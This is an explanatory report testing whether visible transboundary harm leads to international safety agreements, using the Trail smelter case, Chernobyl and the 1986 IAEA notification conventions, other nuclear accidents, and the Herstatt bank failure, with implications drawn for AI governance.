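# Transboundary visibility of harm as a condition for international safety cooperation

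## What the claim says and how to test it

Histories of international safety cooperation, in fields such as nuclear power, banking and infectious disease, often begin with an accident, but most accidents lead to no international rules. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The harm was too small to measure, and the accident mainly reinforced American safety regulation that was already tightening. In 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and spread radioactive material across Europe. Within months governments had agreed on two treaties through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for nuclear cooperation. *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), AI Impacts' catalogue of alarming events and the policies that followed them, includes both accidents. Why did Chernobyl lead to international rules when the response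 to Three Mile Island stayed domestic?

A common explanation for the international safety cooperation that followed Chernobyl is that the harm visibly crossed borders. People offer the same explanation for the Basel Committee on banking supervision, which central banks set up after the German bank Herstatt collapsed in 1974, and for the health regulations of 2005, which followed the 2003 spread of the disease SARS. "Transboundary harm" here means damage suffered in one country from a cause located or controlled in another. "Transboundary visibility" is a narrower condition. It requires that harm cross a border, that someone the source does not control detect it, and that someone trace it to that source.

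The claim matters for AI because some researchers now expect AI rules to come about the same way. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues at the London policy institute Chatham House argue that rivalry between the United States and China has made binding agreement close to impossible, but that a crisis could open a narrow path to it.

### Three versions of the claim

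"Visible cross-border harm leads to cooperation" can mean three different things. Write V for transboundary visibility and C for an international agreement.

- Visibility is necessary: C never happens without V. A single agreement reached without visible cross-border harm refutes this.
- Visibility is sufficient: whenever V happens, C follows. A single case of visible harm and no agreement refutes this.
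- Visibility makes cooperation likelier: P(C | V) > P(C | not V). No single case can refute this.

These claims are easy to confuse. Wilkinson and colleagues write that rapid progress on AI governance may become possible only once the consequences of inaction become too severe, which is a hedged claim of necessity. Their "crisis" is broader than V, since it need not begin in one country and hurt another. They reject sufficiency outright because, in their account, past crises often produced some kind of governance but did not reliably produce good governance. This leaves mainly the claim about likelihood.

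That version is the most plausible and the hardest to test. Chernobyl, Herstatt and SARS are famous because rules followed them. A list of successes looks the same whether visible harm led to agreement in three cases out of three or three out of thirty. A fair test therefore has to count the cases where visible harm led to no agreement, and the agreements reached without an accident.

Comparing Three Mile Island with Chernobyl gives the claim only limited support. Unlike Three Mile Island, Chernobyl crossed borders, but it was also far worse, with about 30 people dead within three months. Severity alone might explain the different response. The mere existence of a forum can't explain it, because the IAEA existed at the time of both accidents.

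### Five steps from harm to rules

Splitting the path from accident to agreement into steps makes it easier to see where a given case succeeded or stalled. The five steps below are a way to compare cases, not an established theory.

1. Harm crosses a border.
2. Someone the source does not control detects it.
3. Someone traces it to a cause and a responsible party.
4. States with the power to act see themselves as exposed.
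5. A forum turns their concern into rules.

Steps 1 to 3 make up transboundary visibility. Step 2 specifies an outside observer because a government or company can keep quiet about what only its own instruments detect. Step 3 is attribution, which requires identifying both what caused the harm and where it came from. Investigators may know which substance killed the trees and still disagree about whose chimney released it.

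Politics enters at steps 4 and 5. A state can feel exposed because it suffered the harm, or because it runs the same kind of plant and could have a similar accident. The second reason matters for the necessity version, since fear of an accident at home can spread without any harm crossing a border. Exposure also matters more when the exposed states can pressure the source state or offer it something. Harm to a weak neighbor may pass only the first three steps.

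### Why the border matters

When the cause and victims of a harm are in the same country, that country's government can act alone, for example by passing a law or by inspecting or closing a plant. It has no such authority over a source in another country.

Suppose a factory in country A does $30 million of damage a year at home and $90 million in country B. A filter that would stop all of it costs $50 million a year. A single government ruling both countries would order the filter, since $50 million prevents $120 million of damage. A's government counts only the losses at home, so it sees a $50 million cost for a $30 million benefit and doesn't order the filter. Economists call the $90 million of damage in B an externality, which is a cost that falls on people other than those who make the decision causing it.

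The two governments can still bargain. Ordering the filter leaves A worse off by 20, so any payment from B between 20 and 90 makes both better off. If B can trace only 10 of its 90 in losses to the factory, it will offer at most 10. A needs more than 20, so the deal fails even though the damage is the same. This is the simplest economic reason to expect visibility to matter.

Mutual exposure to harm is a better basis for safety rules than paying a neighbor to stop harming you. Suppose B has an identical factory that does 30 of damage in B and 90 in A. Each government still loses 20 if it alone orders a filter. If both order one, each spends 50, avoids 120 and gains 70. But each would gain 90 if only the other ordered one. So both have reason to want a common rule and to check that the other is keeping it.

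### The no-harm rule

International law gives the injured state a better option than paying a bribe. The legal starting point is a dispute over a lead and zinc smelter at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles from the American border. The plant's sulphur emissions rose from about 4,700 tons a month in 1924 to nearly 10,000 in 1930, and the fumes damaged land in Washington State. The proceedings, reprinted in the United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941), show how slowly even a simple case can pass through the five steps.

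A farmer named J. H. Stroh made the first formal complaint in 1926. The company investigated, found that it was causing damage and paid several farmers. The US government took up the matter in 1927. A joint commission of the two countries assessed the damage before 1932 at $350,000, and in 1933 the US government complained that the fumes were still causing harm. A 1935 convention settled the earlier damage for that sum and sent the rest of the dispute to a three-member tribunal, which issued decisions in 1938 and 1941.

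The trees' poor condition was easy to detect and nobody disputed it, but the experts disagreed about its cause, which took years of work to establish. The tribunal treated the existence of injury, its cause and the resulting damage as separate points to prove. It relied heavily on automatic sulphur dioxide recorders installed by each government, which logged when the fumes arrived and how concentrated they were.

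In 1941 the tribunal stated what lawyers now call the no-harm rule. No state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the case is of "serious consequence" and "clear and convincing evidence" establishes the injury. The tribunal held Canada responsible for a private company's conduct and imposed emission controls on the plant. It knew of no earlier international ruling on air pollution, so it drew on US Supreme Court cases between American states. New York had lost one of these cases, over sewage in New York Bay, because equally reliable experts disagreed about what the discharge would do. The rule's standard of proof thus makes step 3 a legal requirement.

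The final award came fifteen years after Stroh's complaint, even though the case involved two friendly governments and a single plant. The dispute ended with compensation and with controls on that plant, but no common standard for smelters in general. This counts against a strong reading of the sufficiency version.

The fullest later statement of the rule is the *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) by the International Law Commission, the UN body that develops and codifies international law. The articles require a state to take all appropriate measures to prevent "significant" transboundary harm, or at least to minimize the risk of it. Significant harm must be more than detectable but need not be serious or substantial, so the threshold is lower than in the Trail award. The harm must have a real detrimental effect on something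 like health, property or agriculture, and it must be measurable by objective standards. The duty is one of due diligence, which means a state must make proper efforts, such as passing and enforcing safety laws, but need not guarantee that no accident will happen.

The duty also applies before any damage occurs, so on paper governments need no accident to start cooperating. The Commission defined risk by combining probability with magnitude, so the duty covers both a high chance of significant harm and a low chance of disaster. Neighbors likely to suffer the harm have a right to take part in managing the risk, but they cannot veto the activity.

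The articles cover only harm caused by an activity's physical consequences. The Commission adopted this restriction to keep out the effects of monetary and socio-economic policy. The articles would therefore exclude losses from a foreign bank failure, and probably many harms done through software, although the case for covering a program that caused a blackout in a neighboring country would be much stronger.

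The articles have had modest success. Pemmaraju (2023), the International Law Commission's former special rapporteur on the subject, recalls in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the UN General Assembly "took note" of them. As of July 2015, the Commission's index page for this work, *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, listed no treaty based on them.

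In an advisory opinion of July 2025, however, the International Court of Justice traced the underlying duty to the Trail award and treated it as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. The Court applied the duty to greenhouse gases, where the harm comes from many countries' combined emissions and any one state's share may be hard to identify. A legal duty can therefore apply even when harm is hard to attribute, but the factory example suggests that a political bargain will often fail under those conditions.

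### Why attention is not enough

Law defines what governments owe each other, but it doesn't explain why they suddenly take up a problem that experts have known about for years. Political scientists usually explain this with John Kingdon's 1984 theory of "multiple streams," which grew out of an earlier model of organizations. In that model, according to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), problems, solutions, participants and occasions for decision often exist independently and combine unpredictably.

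Kingdon described three streams in politics. The problem stream contains the issues competing for officials' attention. The policy stream contains proposals specialists have worked out, often long before anyone in power wants them. The politics stream covers who holds office, what interest groups want and how officials read the public mood. When the streams join, a window opens, and people who have been promoting a solution can attach it to a current problem. An accident mainly affects the problem stream. If there is no workable proposal, or nobody in office wants to adopt one, attention fades and the rules stay the same.

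Kingdon counted focusing events among the forces that push a problem forward. He used the term for crises and disasters, but also for powerful symbols and a policymaker's personal experience. The political scientist Thomas Birkland, who compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster*, proposed a tighter definition in 1997. A potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It does harm, or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and that harm is or could be concentrated on a particular place or community. Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time. Birkland called such events "potential" because nobody can tell in advance which disasters will change policy. In a 2018 workshop paper, he argued that Kingdon's idea had been too broad.

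Many disasters do not lead to policy change. In *During Disaster*, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) point to school shootings in the United States, which attract attention but seldom change the law, partly because opposing camps promote rival accounts of the problem. By contrast, the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues also review earlier research and find that opportunities for policy change tend to come from repeated experience of the same problem rather than from single events. Even a new law can be weak evidence of change, since many laws passed after disasters only increase funding for existing programs.

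The same team tested whether COVID-19 fit Birkland's definition. They measured how well case numbers in several disease outbreaks between 1995 and 2020 predicted mentions in the *New York Times* and the *Congressional Record*, then examined American policymaking during the pandemic. COVID-19 profoundly affected both the media and congressional agendas. Yet it was neither sudden nor a surprise to experts, it was not confined to one place, and it had not yet produced lessons that officials could apply to similar hazards. Few harms have crossed more borders, so this case is a problem for anyone who equates visibility with impact.

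A focusing event is therefore different from transboundary visibility. The *Exxon Valdez* spill was a focusing event inside one country, whereas the Trail fumes were visible across a border for years but were not a sudden event. People debating AI often use the term "warning shot" instead, usually for an event short of catastrophe that makes larger future risks credible to decision-makers. AI Impacts notes that writers use the term inconsistently, and quotes a definition under which the event must itself be a global catastrophe. Under either definition, a warning shot need not start in one country and do its damage in another.

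Most of this research concerns politics within a single country, usually the United States. The conditions for action between countries are stricter because each government has its own politics stream, policy windows may open in some capitals and not in others, and there is no world legislature with a draft bill ready. Steps 4 and 5 therefore deserve separate treatment, and attention that would be enough to change a national law may achieve nothing internationally.

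### Three outcomes that people confuse

"Cooperation" also needs unpacking, because the standard examples produced different things.

A notification duty requires a government to tell other countries promptly about an event that may affect them. One of the two 1986 conventions created such a duty for nuclear accidents, and the 2005 health regulations strengthened one for outbreaks. This kind of duty is relatively easy to accept because a government can promise to report accidents without changing how its reactors run, although it gives up some freedom to hide embarrassing news.

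A standing committee brings officials together regularly to compare practices and work out common approaches. The Basel Committee is the usual example. Such a committee may shape national rules over decades without the power to bind anyone, so it would be a mistake to judge it by its first year's output.

Binding standards require governments to change how an activity is carried out. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, for example, set a schedule for phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Standards are the most demanding form of cooperation, because companies have to alter products or equipment and each government has to trust that its rivals are doing the same. In the two-factory example, only a binding standard gets the filters installed.

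National reactions do not belong on this list, even when a foreign accident prompts them. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, Germany decided to close all its reactors, a large policy change that required no agreement with other countries.

By this measure, Chernobyl, the most famous case, is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. The 1986 conventions covered early notification of a nuclear accident and assistance afterward, but neither set rules for building or operating reactors safely. Chernobyl may be good evidence that visible harm can quickly produce a duty to warn, but poor evidence that it produces common safety standards.

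## Chernobyl: radiation detected in Sweden and the duty to notify

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded at 1:23 a.m. on Saturday, 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not warn other countries. For the next two and a half days, the main evidence abroad was radioactive fallout carried northwest by wind and rain. Swedish scientists then traced it to a short list of Soviet power plants in less than one working day.

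### From a pair of shoes to five candidate sites

At about seven on Monday morning, 28 April, a routine check at Forsmark, a nuclear plant north of Stockholm, found radioactivity on the soles of an engineer's shoes. The staff suspected their own plant. According to a log of the day republished by Laka, a Dutch archive on nuclear power, checks within about an hour found no contamination from the three reactor units, but the grounds outside were contaminated. Managers alerted the authorities soon after ten, began looking for a leak and evacuated everyone they could spare. The radiology supervisor, Lars Wahlström, recalled that staff even searched inside the chimney. He also phoned the Studsvik research center, where managers, also wrongly, thought the release was coming from one of their own laboratories.

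Readings from elsewhere, reported in the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986), cleared Forsmark, because a leak at one Swedish plant would not easily explain them all. Studsvik, about 200 km down the coast, reported abnormal levels that morning. Finland and Denmark confirmed that they had also measured raised radiation, and Sweden's three other nuclear plants reported the same during the afternoon.

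At 12:15 Sweden's defense research institute heard about Forsmark and analyzed an air sample it had just taken in Stockholm. The mix of isotopes, which are versions of an element that differ in mass, showed that a reactor accident had happened somewhere. For example, bombs and reactors both produce caesium-137 when they split atoms, but a bomb's explosion is too brief to make much caesium-134. That isotope forms mainly when stable caesium, itself a product of fission, absorbs a neutron, and it builds up over months in a running reactor. A filter that ran near Stockholm from 28 to 30 April held about half as much caesium-134 as caesium-137, measured by radioactivity, which points to reactor fuel.

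Each morning the Swedish weather service sent the defense institute calculations, based on wind data, of where the air over its sampling stations had come from. That morning's air had reached Stockholm from Ukraine, Belarus and the Baltic republics, which excluded every Swedish reactor and left five possible Soviet sites: Ignalina, Rovno, Chernobyl, Kursk and Novovoronezh. The radiation institute had the list by about one o'clock. That afternoon air force jets collected samples over the Baltic, partly to rule out the remote possibility that a nuclear-powered satellite had fallen to earth.

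Sweden had built this equipment to monitor nuclear weapons tests, not foreign reactor accidents. The air samplers were there to verify test bans, and a separate network of 25 radiation gauges dated from the weapons tests of around 1960. Some of those gauges had registered the rise on Sunday, but nobody collected their data systematically until after the alarm at Forsmark. *Soviets say reactor damaged in Ukraine nuclear accident* (Christensen, 1986) quotes a Swedish official as saying that Finland had also found high concentrations on Sunday. Detection therefore required a working instrument, someone looking at it and a reason to tell others. Forsmark had all three because its staff believed the emergency was at their own plant.

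### What Moscow could and couldn't hide

On Monday a Swedish diplomat in Moscow telephoned three Soviet agencies responsible for atomic energy and electric power. All three said they could not explain the readings, Schmemann reported that day in *Soviet Announces Nuclear Accident at Electric Plant*. At nine in the evening, Moscow time, Soviet television read a four-sentence statement. It said that one reactor at Chernobyl was damaged, but did not give the time of the accident or the size of the release. The news agency Tass followed with a dispatch about nuclear mishaps in the United States.

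Swedish pressure may not have been the only reason for the statement. Politburo notes published by the National Security Archive record the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, urging colleagues to issue one quickly. But the Soviet Union publicly admitted the accident only after Sweden had asked for an explanation and three agencies had claimed to know nothing.

The Soviet government controlled the plant and the Soviet press, but it could not stop the wind from carrying radiation to filters in Stockholm. Each additional country's readings made it harder to dismiss the first as a faulty instrument or Western propaganda. Moscow could still dispute the accident's severity. The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviets* reported that in early May Radio Moscow called the damage "insignificant" and Tass accused Washington of creating hysteria. In those same days, the Soviet government invited the head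 of the IAEA, Hans Blix, to Moscow.

Surveys later mapped the fallout across Europe. The table shows how much land in each country received at least 37 kilobecquerels of caesium-137 per square meter, and how much of that land received at least 185. The figures come from the IAEA's 2006 review of the accident's environmental effects. A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second, and 37 kilobecquerels per square meter was about ten times what weapons tests had left in Europe.

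| Country | Area at or above 37 kBq/m² (km²) | Area at or above 185 kBq/m² (km²) |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 57,900 | 8,100 |
| Belarus | 46,500 | 16,600 |
| Ukraine | 41,900 | 4,700 |
| Sweden | 12,000 | none |
| Finland | 11,500 | none |
| Austria | 8,600 | none |
| Norway | 5,200 | none |
| Bulgaria | 4,800 | none |
| Switzerland | 1,300 | none |
| Greece | 1,200 | none |

The amount of fallout depended as much on rain as on distance. Rain washed caesium out of the passing cloud, so neighboring districts could receive very different amounts. The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection later reported average caesium deposits of 11 kilobecquerels per square meter in Finland, 10 in Sweden, 5.1 in Norway and 1.2 in Denmark. Deposits exceeded 85 around the Swedish towns of Gävle and Sundsvall and reached 200 in some spots.

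Sweden, the country that exposed the accident, suffered real but modest harm. The radiation institute estimated that people in the worst-hit areas who spent eight hours a day outdoors would receive about 4 millisieverts in 1986, roughly what a person might get from natural sources in a year or two. The practical losses were more obvious. Farmers kept cows indoors, in some regions until late June, and many reindeer in the north carried far more caesium than the limit for food. Officials advised against eating fish from 14 municipalities, and tourism fell. Chernobyl thus shows that harm can be highly visible across a border without being severe there, even when it is catastrophic at its source.

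### The French dispute

France had plenty of instruments but still argued about whether the fallout mattered. The cloud arrived around 30 April. The government's radiation protection service, under Pierre Pellerin, reported that radioactivity had risen but said the increase had no significance for public health. On 6 May the agriculture ministry declared that French territory had been completely spared because of its distance from Chernobyl. In neighbouring Germany, authorities were restricting milk and fresh vegetables.

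The ministry's statement was false. France's radiation institute later reconstructed the fallout and found more than 20 kilobecquerels of caesium-137 per square meter in parts of eastern France and Corsica, about twice the Swedish average. Critics founded an independent laboratory, CRIIRAD, in 1986 to take their own measurements. The story that officials had said the cloud stopped at the border became a national joke, although Pellerin denied saying so.

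It was harder to establish whether the fallout had made anyone ill. CRIIRAD and thyroid patients filed a criminal complaint in 2001, and investigators later targeted Pellerin for allegedly misleading the public. A Paris appeals court dismissed the case in 2011, finding that a causal link between the fallout and the patients' illnesses could not be scientifically established, and France's highest court upheld the decision the next year. The deposits were measurable and their source was beyond dispute, but injury to any one person remained unproven. Chernobyl's reputation as a case of perfectly clear harm obscures this difference between tracing fallout to its source and proving that it injured someone.

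One plausible reason for the official calm in France is that it had a large nuclear industry to protect. According to the IAEA's 2006 review, authorities in the Soviet Union withheld information, and similar behavior in many other countries bred distrust. Openness did not guarantee trust. Sweden's radiation institute published its data as they came in, but it had to revise early estimates, and the organizations reporting measurements used different units. Up to 2,000 worried people a day got through to its switchboard.

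The treaties went ahead despite the French dispute because enough other governments had radiation measurements and felt exposed. France signed both. Where only one or two states have evidence, a victim state that plays down its own harm could be a much greater obstacle to agreement.

### A treaty text that was nearly ready

Much of the content of the September 1986 treaties existed before the disaster, although they look like a sudden response to it. Watanabe, in *Multilateral conventions*, traces the idea of international help after a radiation accident back to an IAEA plan of 1959. Four Nordic countries signed an assistance agreement with the agency in 1963, and several European governments made bilateral agreements on notification and assistance from 1977 onward. According to the US audit office GAO, 44 of 56 countries said in a 1982 IAEA survey that they might be unable to handle a major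 radiation accident alone.

Experts from 19 countries, including the Soviet Union, took part in meetings that produced the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985). The guidelines recommended that states report any actual or potential release that might cross an international boundary and "could be of radiological safety significance". This wording, which dates from fifteen months before Chernobyl, is close to that of the later treaty. The guidelines also covered contact points staffed around the clock and most of the information that the state where an accident happened should send.

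Their weaknesses were that they were voluntary and envisaged arrangements only between neighboring countries. Their practical test for immediate notification was whether a plant's emergency planning zone reached into the next country. Sweden was more than 1,000 km from Chernobyl, far outside any such zone. The accident created the political demand for a binding rule and showed that the rule had to cover more than neighboring countries.

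On 21 May 1986 the IAEA's Board of Governors decided to convene a group to draft two agreements, according to the agency's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). Experts from 62 countries finished both drafts in five weeks, by mid-August. Soviet specialists first explained the accident in detail after that, at a review meeting in Vienna from 25 to 29 August. They mostly blamed the operators, but in 1992 IAEA advisers assigned more of the blame to the reactor's design.

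This order of events matters for the five steps because the drafters knew which plant the fallout had come from but had not yet heard the Soviet account of why the reactor exploded. Knowing the source is enough for a duty to warn, but a rule about how to build or run reactors requires knowing the cause.

The IAEA's General Conference adopted both conventions on 26 September, five months after the explosion. The early notification convention entered into force on 27 October and the assistance convention the following February. Each needed the consent of only three states to take effect, which helps explain the speed. Participation was still broad, and by August 1987 the United States, the Soviet Union, Israel and Iran had all at least signed both. The assistance convention asks states to tell the IAEA in advance which experts and equipment they could offer, and it has requests go through the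 agency.

### What triggers the duty

Article 1 of the notification treaty, whose text appears in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), sets four conditions, and all of them must hold:

1. An accident involves a listed facility or activity of a member state, or of a person or company under its jurisdiction or control. The list includes any nuclear reactor "wherever located", fuel and waste facilities, transport, and reactors in space.
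2. Radioactive material escapes or is likely to.
3. The release has crossed an international border or may do so.
4. It could matter for radiological safety in another state.

Because of the words "likely" and "may", a government must report before anyone abroad has measured anything, so the duty does not depend on visible harm, even though states created it in response to visible harm. The state must notify the IAEA and the countries that the release may physically affect "forthwith", giving the nature and time of the accident and, where appropriate, its exact location. It must then promptly send whatever information it has on the cause, the amount and composition of the release, the weather, monitoring results and protective measures, and keep this up to date. The Soviet statement of 28 April contained almost none of this.

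The fourth condition is the weak one because Article 1 gives no numerical threshold, and the state where the accident happened is the first to judge whether a release could matter to other states. That state also has the strongest motive to decide that the release couldn't. Anyone writing notification rules for AI incidents would face the same problem. The treaty prescribes no penalty for failing to notify, and when a state joins, it can opt out of arbitration and of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction.

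Accidents outside the list, such as those with nuclear weapons, fall under Article 3, under which states "may" report them but don't have to. Several governments declared in 1986 that they were ready to do so anyway. Another article requires the IAEA to study, on request, how to set up radiation monitoring in a non-nuclear country that borders a nuclear state outside the treaty, evidently because the drafters did not want to rely on promises alone.

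### Reactor safety stayed national

The IAEA's *Draft of a Final Document* (1986), prepared for the session that adopted the two conventions, reaffirmed that each country was itself responsible for the safety of its nuclear facilities. Some delegates wanted to go further. According to the IAEA's record of the debate, Hungary's delegate called the conventions "merely the first step" and recalled a broader Soviet proposal.

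Governments did not adopt a treaty on safety itself, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, until 1994. The push came largely from Western concern about Soviet-designed reactors in eastern Europe after the communist governments there fell. The convention applies to civil nuclear power plants on land. It requires members to have safety laws and a regulator separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power, and to review their existing plants. Its preamble expressly describes a commitment to fundamental principles rather than detailed standards. If a plant cannot be made safe, the government should close it as soon as practically possible, but may consider energy needs and economic effects when choosing the date.

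Members enforce their obligations through peer review. Every three years or so, each member submits a report on how it meets them, and the others send questions and discuss the report at a meeting. A government with an unsafe reactor risks embarrassment, but it does not face inspectors with the power to shut the plant.

Plant operators moved sooner, founding the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989. Its teams visit members' plants and compare them with good practice. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI governance, points out that WANO copied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the US industry had created in December 1979 after Three Mile Island. That accident produced no treaty, but it led to the model for an international safety body ten years later. WANO generally keeps its plant reviews confidential, which encourages candor among operators but prevents outsiders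 from judging how well the system works.

Some of the biggest reductions in risk came from bargains instead. Ukraine closed Chernobyl's last working reactor in December 2000 under a 1995 agreement in which the G7 countries and the European Commission promised financial support. Lithuania shut Ignalina, one of the five sites on Sweden's list, as a condition of joining the European Union, which helped pay for the closure. This is the two-country factory problem from the previous section, and the exposed states solved it by paying the source country or offering it something it wanted.

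### Kyshtym, Three Mile Island and Fukushima

Three other accidents help us judge how much of the 1986 response was due to visibility across borders, though none of them isolates that factor. The levels below come from the international scale for nuclear events, which runs from 1 to 7.

| Accident | Level | Harm across borders | Known abroad | International result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyshtym, 1957 | 6 | None established | Years later | None |
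| Three Mile Island, 1979 | 5 | None | At once | Voluntary safety reviews |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | 7 | Widespread | Within three days | Two treaties in five months |
| Fukushima, 2011 | 7 | Traces | At once | Action plan and non-binding declaration |

The Kyshtym accident occurred on 29 September 1957, when a tank of radioactive waste that had lost its cooling exploded at Mayak, a secret plutonium complex in the southern Urals. The plume stretched about 300 km to the northeast and stayed largely inside the Soviet Union, and the authorities moved some 10,000 people without publicly explaining why. The exiled biologist Zhores Medvedev described the disaster in 1976, but the government confirmed it only in 1989. In April 1986, when Tass called Chernobyl the first Soviet nuclear accident, Western newspapers already knew enough to mention Kyshtym. But without measurements, the rumors had put no pressure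 on Moscow. Even if other countries had detected the accident in 1957, it might not have led to a treaty, because the IAEA was only two months old.

A second test came in 2017, probably from Mayak, when monitoring stations across Europe picked up radioactive ruthenium that no government had reported releasing. Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues (2019), in *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium*, combined some 1,300 measurements and traced the cloud to a reprocessing plant in the southern Urals, possibly Mayak. Their data came from 176 stations in 29 countries, according to World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release*, and many of the national networks were set up after Chernobyl or expanded because of it. Physics Today's *Widespread radioactive plume in 2017 likely came from Russia* reports that Russian officials denied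 responsibility.

Detection had improved greatly since 1957, but it led to neither an admission nor a new rule. The levels in Europe were too low to threaten health, so a government in Russia's position could argue that Article 1 did not apply even if it was responsible for the release. Measurements abroad can identify the source of a release without giving other countries a grievance if the harm is trivial.

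Three Mile Island released much less radiation than Kyshtym, but it happened in full public view. About 140,000 people left the area. The United States overhauled operator training and emergency planning, and foreign regulators studied the lessons. The main international result was an IAEA program, begun in 1982, that sends experts to review a plant when its government asks. The two accidents suggest that publicity did more than physical damage to bring about reform, at least domestically.

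The Option Space argues that Three Mile Island exposed failures the United States could fix alone, while Chernobyl showed that no country had a binding duty to warn others. This difference explains the content of the 1986 treaties better than the size of the harm does. Sweden's clearest grievance was that it had learned of the accident from radioactive contamination on a pair of shoes rather than from a Soviet warning, and the notification convention addressed that grievance.

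Fukushima is the nearest match to Chernobyl in severity. After the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011, three reactors melted down, and people around the world watched the accident on television. Instruments across the Northern Hemisphere detected the release, but most of the fallout landed in the Pacific and nearly all the serious damage on land was in Japan. IAEA members adopted a voluntary action plan that September. Switzerland later proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to strengthen its design rules and apply them to existing plants as well as new ones. The United States and Russia, among others, opposed the amendment. In February 2015 the members settled for the Vienna Declaration, which sets similar aims but is not binding.

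Chernobyl's harm crossed borders and Fukushima's mostly didn't, which may partly explain why Chernobyl produced treaties and Fukushima didn't. But by 2011 the duty to notify already existed, and the remaining task was the harder one of agreeing on costly changes to working reactors. States hadn't agreed on such changes within a few months of Chernobyl either.

The European Union tightened its binding rules after Fukushima. In 2014 it amended its nuclear safety directive to require that new plants be designed to avoid large releases, that operators make reasonably practicable improvements to old ones, and that national regulators review each other's work on a chosen safety topic at least every six years. Fukushima had done EU members almost no physical harm, but they had their own reactors to worry about and a body that could already make law for all of them.

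## Herstatt: cross-border bank losses and joint supervision

When a foreign bank fails, its creditors already know who owes them money, whereas Swedish scientists needed air filters and wind data to trace Chernobyl's fallout to its source. Bankhaus Herstatt, a private bank in Cologne, failed in June 1974. By the end of that year, the central banks of the leading market economies had created the committee that now writes international standards for banks. This is weaker evidence than it first appears that visible cross-border harm leads to cooperation, because the committee did not take up the specific danger that Herstatt had exposed, and it agreed on common standards only in 1988, for reasons that scholars dispute.

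### How a currency trade can fail halfway

Suppose a New York bank agrees to sell Herstatt 25 million German marks for $10 million, with both payments due on 26 June. The New York bank has to pay the marks in Frankfurt, and Herstatt has to pay the dollars in New York. Because Frankfurt's banking day starts and ends hours earlier, the marks reach Herstatt in the German morning, while the dollars aren't due until the New York afternoon. In between, the New York bank has paid the marks but hasn't received the dollars.

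How much the New York bank can lose depends on when Herstatt fails. If Herstatt fails before either payment, the bank still has its marks and can sell them to someone else. If the mark has meanwhile fallen by 2%, the bank gets $9.8 million for them and loses $200,000. If Herstatt fails after the bank has paid the marks but before it receives its dollars, the bank has a $10 million claim on an insolvent company and could lose fifty times as much. Bankers call the danger of a failure between the two payments settlement risk, or "Herstatt risk."

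Herstatt was only Germany's 35th-largest bank, but it traded currencies heavily. *Moving Money* (Schenk, 2024), a history based on bank archives, describes some of its trades as fraudulent. German authorities had received repeated warnings about its dealings and had done little. On 26 June the bank supervisor withdrew its license. Herstatt closed at 3:30 p.m., according to *Uncovering FX settlement risk* (2026), an article from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). Chase Manhattan, the correspondent bank that made Herstatt's dollar payments in New York, then stopped all payments from Herstatt's account. Banks that had paid Herstatt marks that morning did not get their dollars.

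German regulators closed Herstatt after the German banking day had ended, when it was still morning in New York. The timing presumably made sense to a supervisor responsible only for German banking. Banks abroad bore most of the cost of closing Herstatt after it had received Deutsche marks but before it had paid the dollars it owed in return.

Estimates of the losses vary widely. The trade magazine International Finance puts the loss to international banking at $620 million, whereas Groenfeldt (2002), in *Institutional Investor*, wrote that Herstatt owed "tens of millions" to correspondent banks in London and New York. The two figures may count different things, and the larger one is poorly documented. Schenk, in The Conversation, described banks' losses that summer as relatively small. Some creditors eventually had to sue for their money.

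### The payments freeze

The surviving banks' reactions did wider damage than the unpaid debts. Norman (2015) reconstructed these reactions from the Bank of England's files in *BoE archives reveal little known lesson from the 1974 failure of Herstatt*. New York banks began holding back payments until the relevant accounts had enough money to cover them. This is prudent for a single bank, but payments stop when every bank waits to be paid first. In early July, Charles Coombs of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York told fellow central bankers at the BIS that clearing had virtually frozen and had run until one in the morning on two or three consecutive days.

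On 1 July the New York Clearing House, the association of banks that ran the dollar payment system, allowed its members to take back a payment the morning after releasing it. Banks used this right only two or three times a day, but London banks that received dollars now had to wait until the next day to be sure of keeping them, so they hesitated to pay out pounds in return. Two Swiss banks sent sterling payments on the condition that they could recall them if the matching dollars didn't arrive. London's clearing banks refused to accept these orders.

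The merchant bank Schroders told the Bank of England on 16 July that it needed half a day to raise six-month deposits, which had previously taken five minutes. Another London bank, Charterhouse Japhet, could get no currency quotations in Switzerland and couldn't deal in Frankfurt. Directors of a third firm feared that the freeze could force a bank into temporary default. According to the BIS, the turmoil subsided only after major central banks signaled that they would lend enough money to keep payments going. Schenk found that the average value of transactions on New York's computerized dollar payment system did not recover until 1986.

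### Clear debts, unclear blame

For Herstatt's direct creditors, the first three of the five steps from harm to rules took hours. Each creditor could look up exactly how much it was owed, by whom and when payment was due. Nobody had to show that Herstatt had caused the loss, whereas experts in the Trail case had spent years arguing about what was killing the trees.

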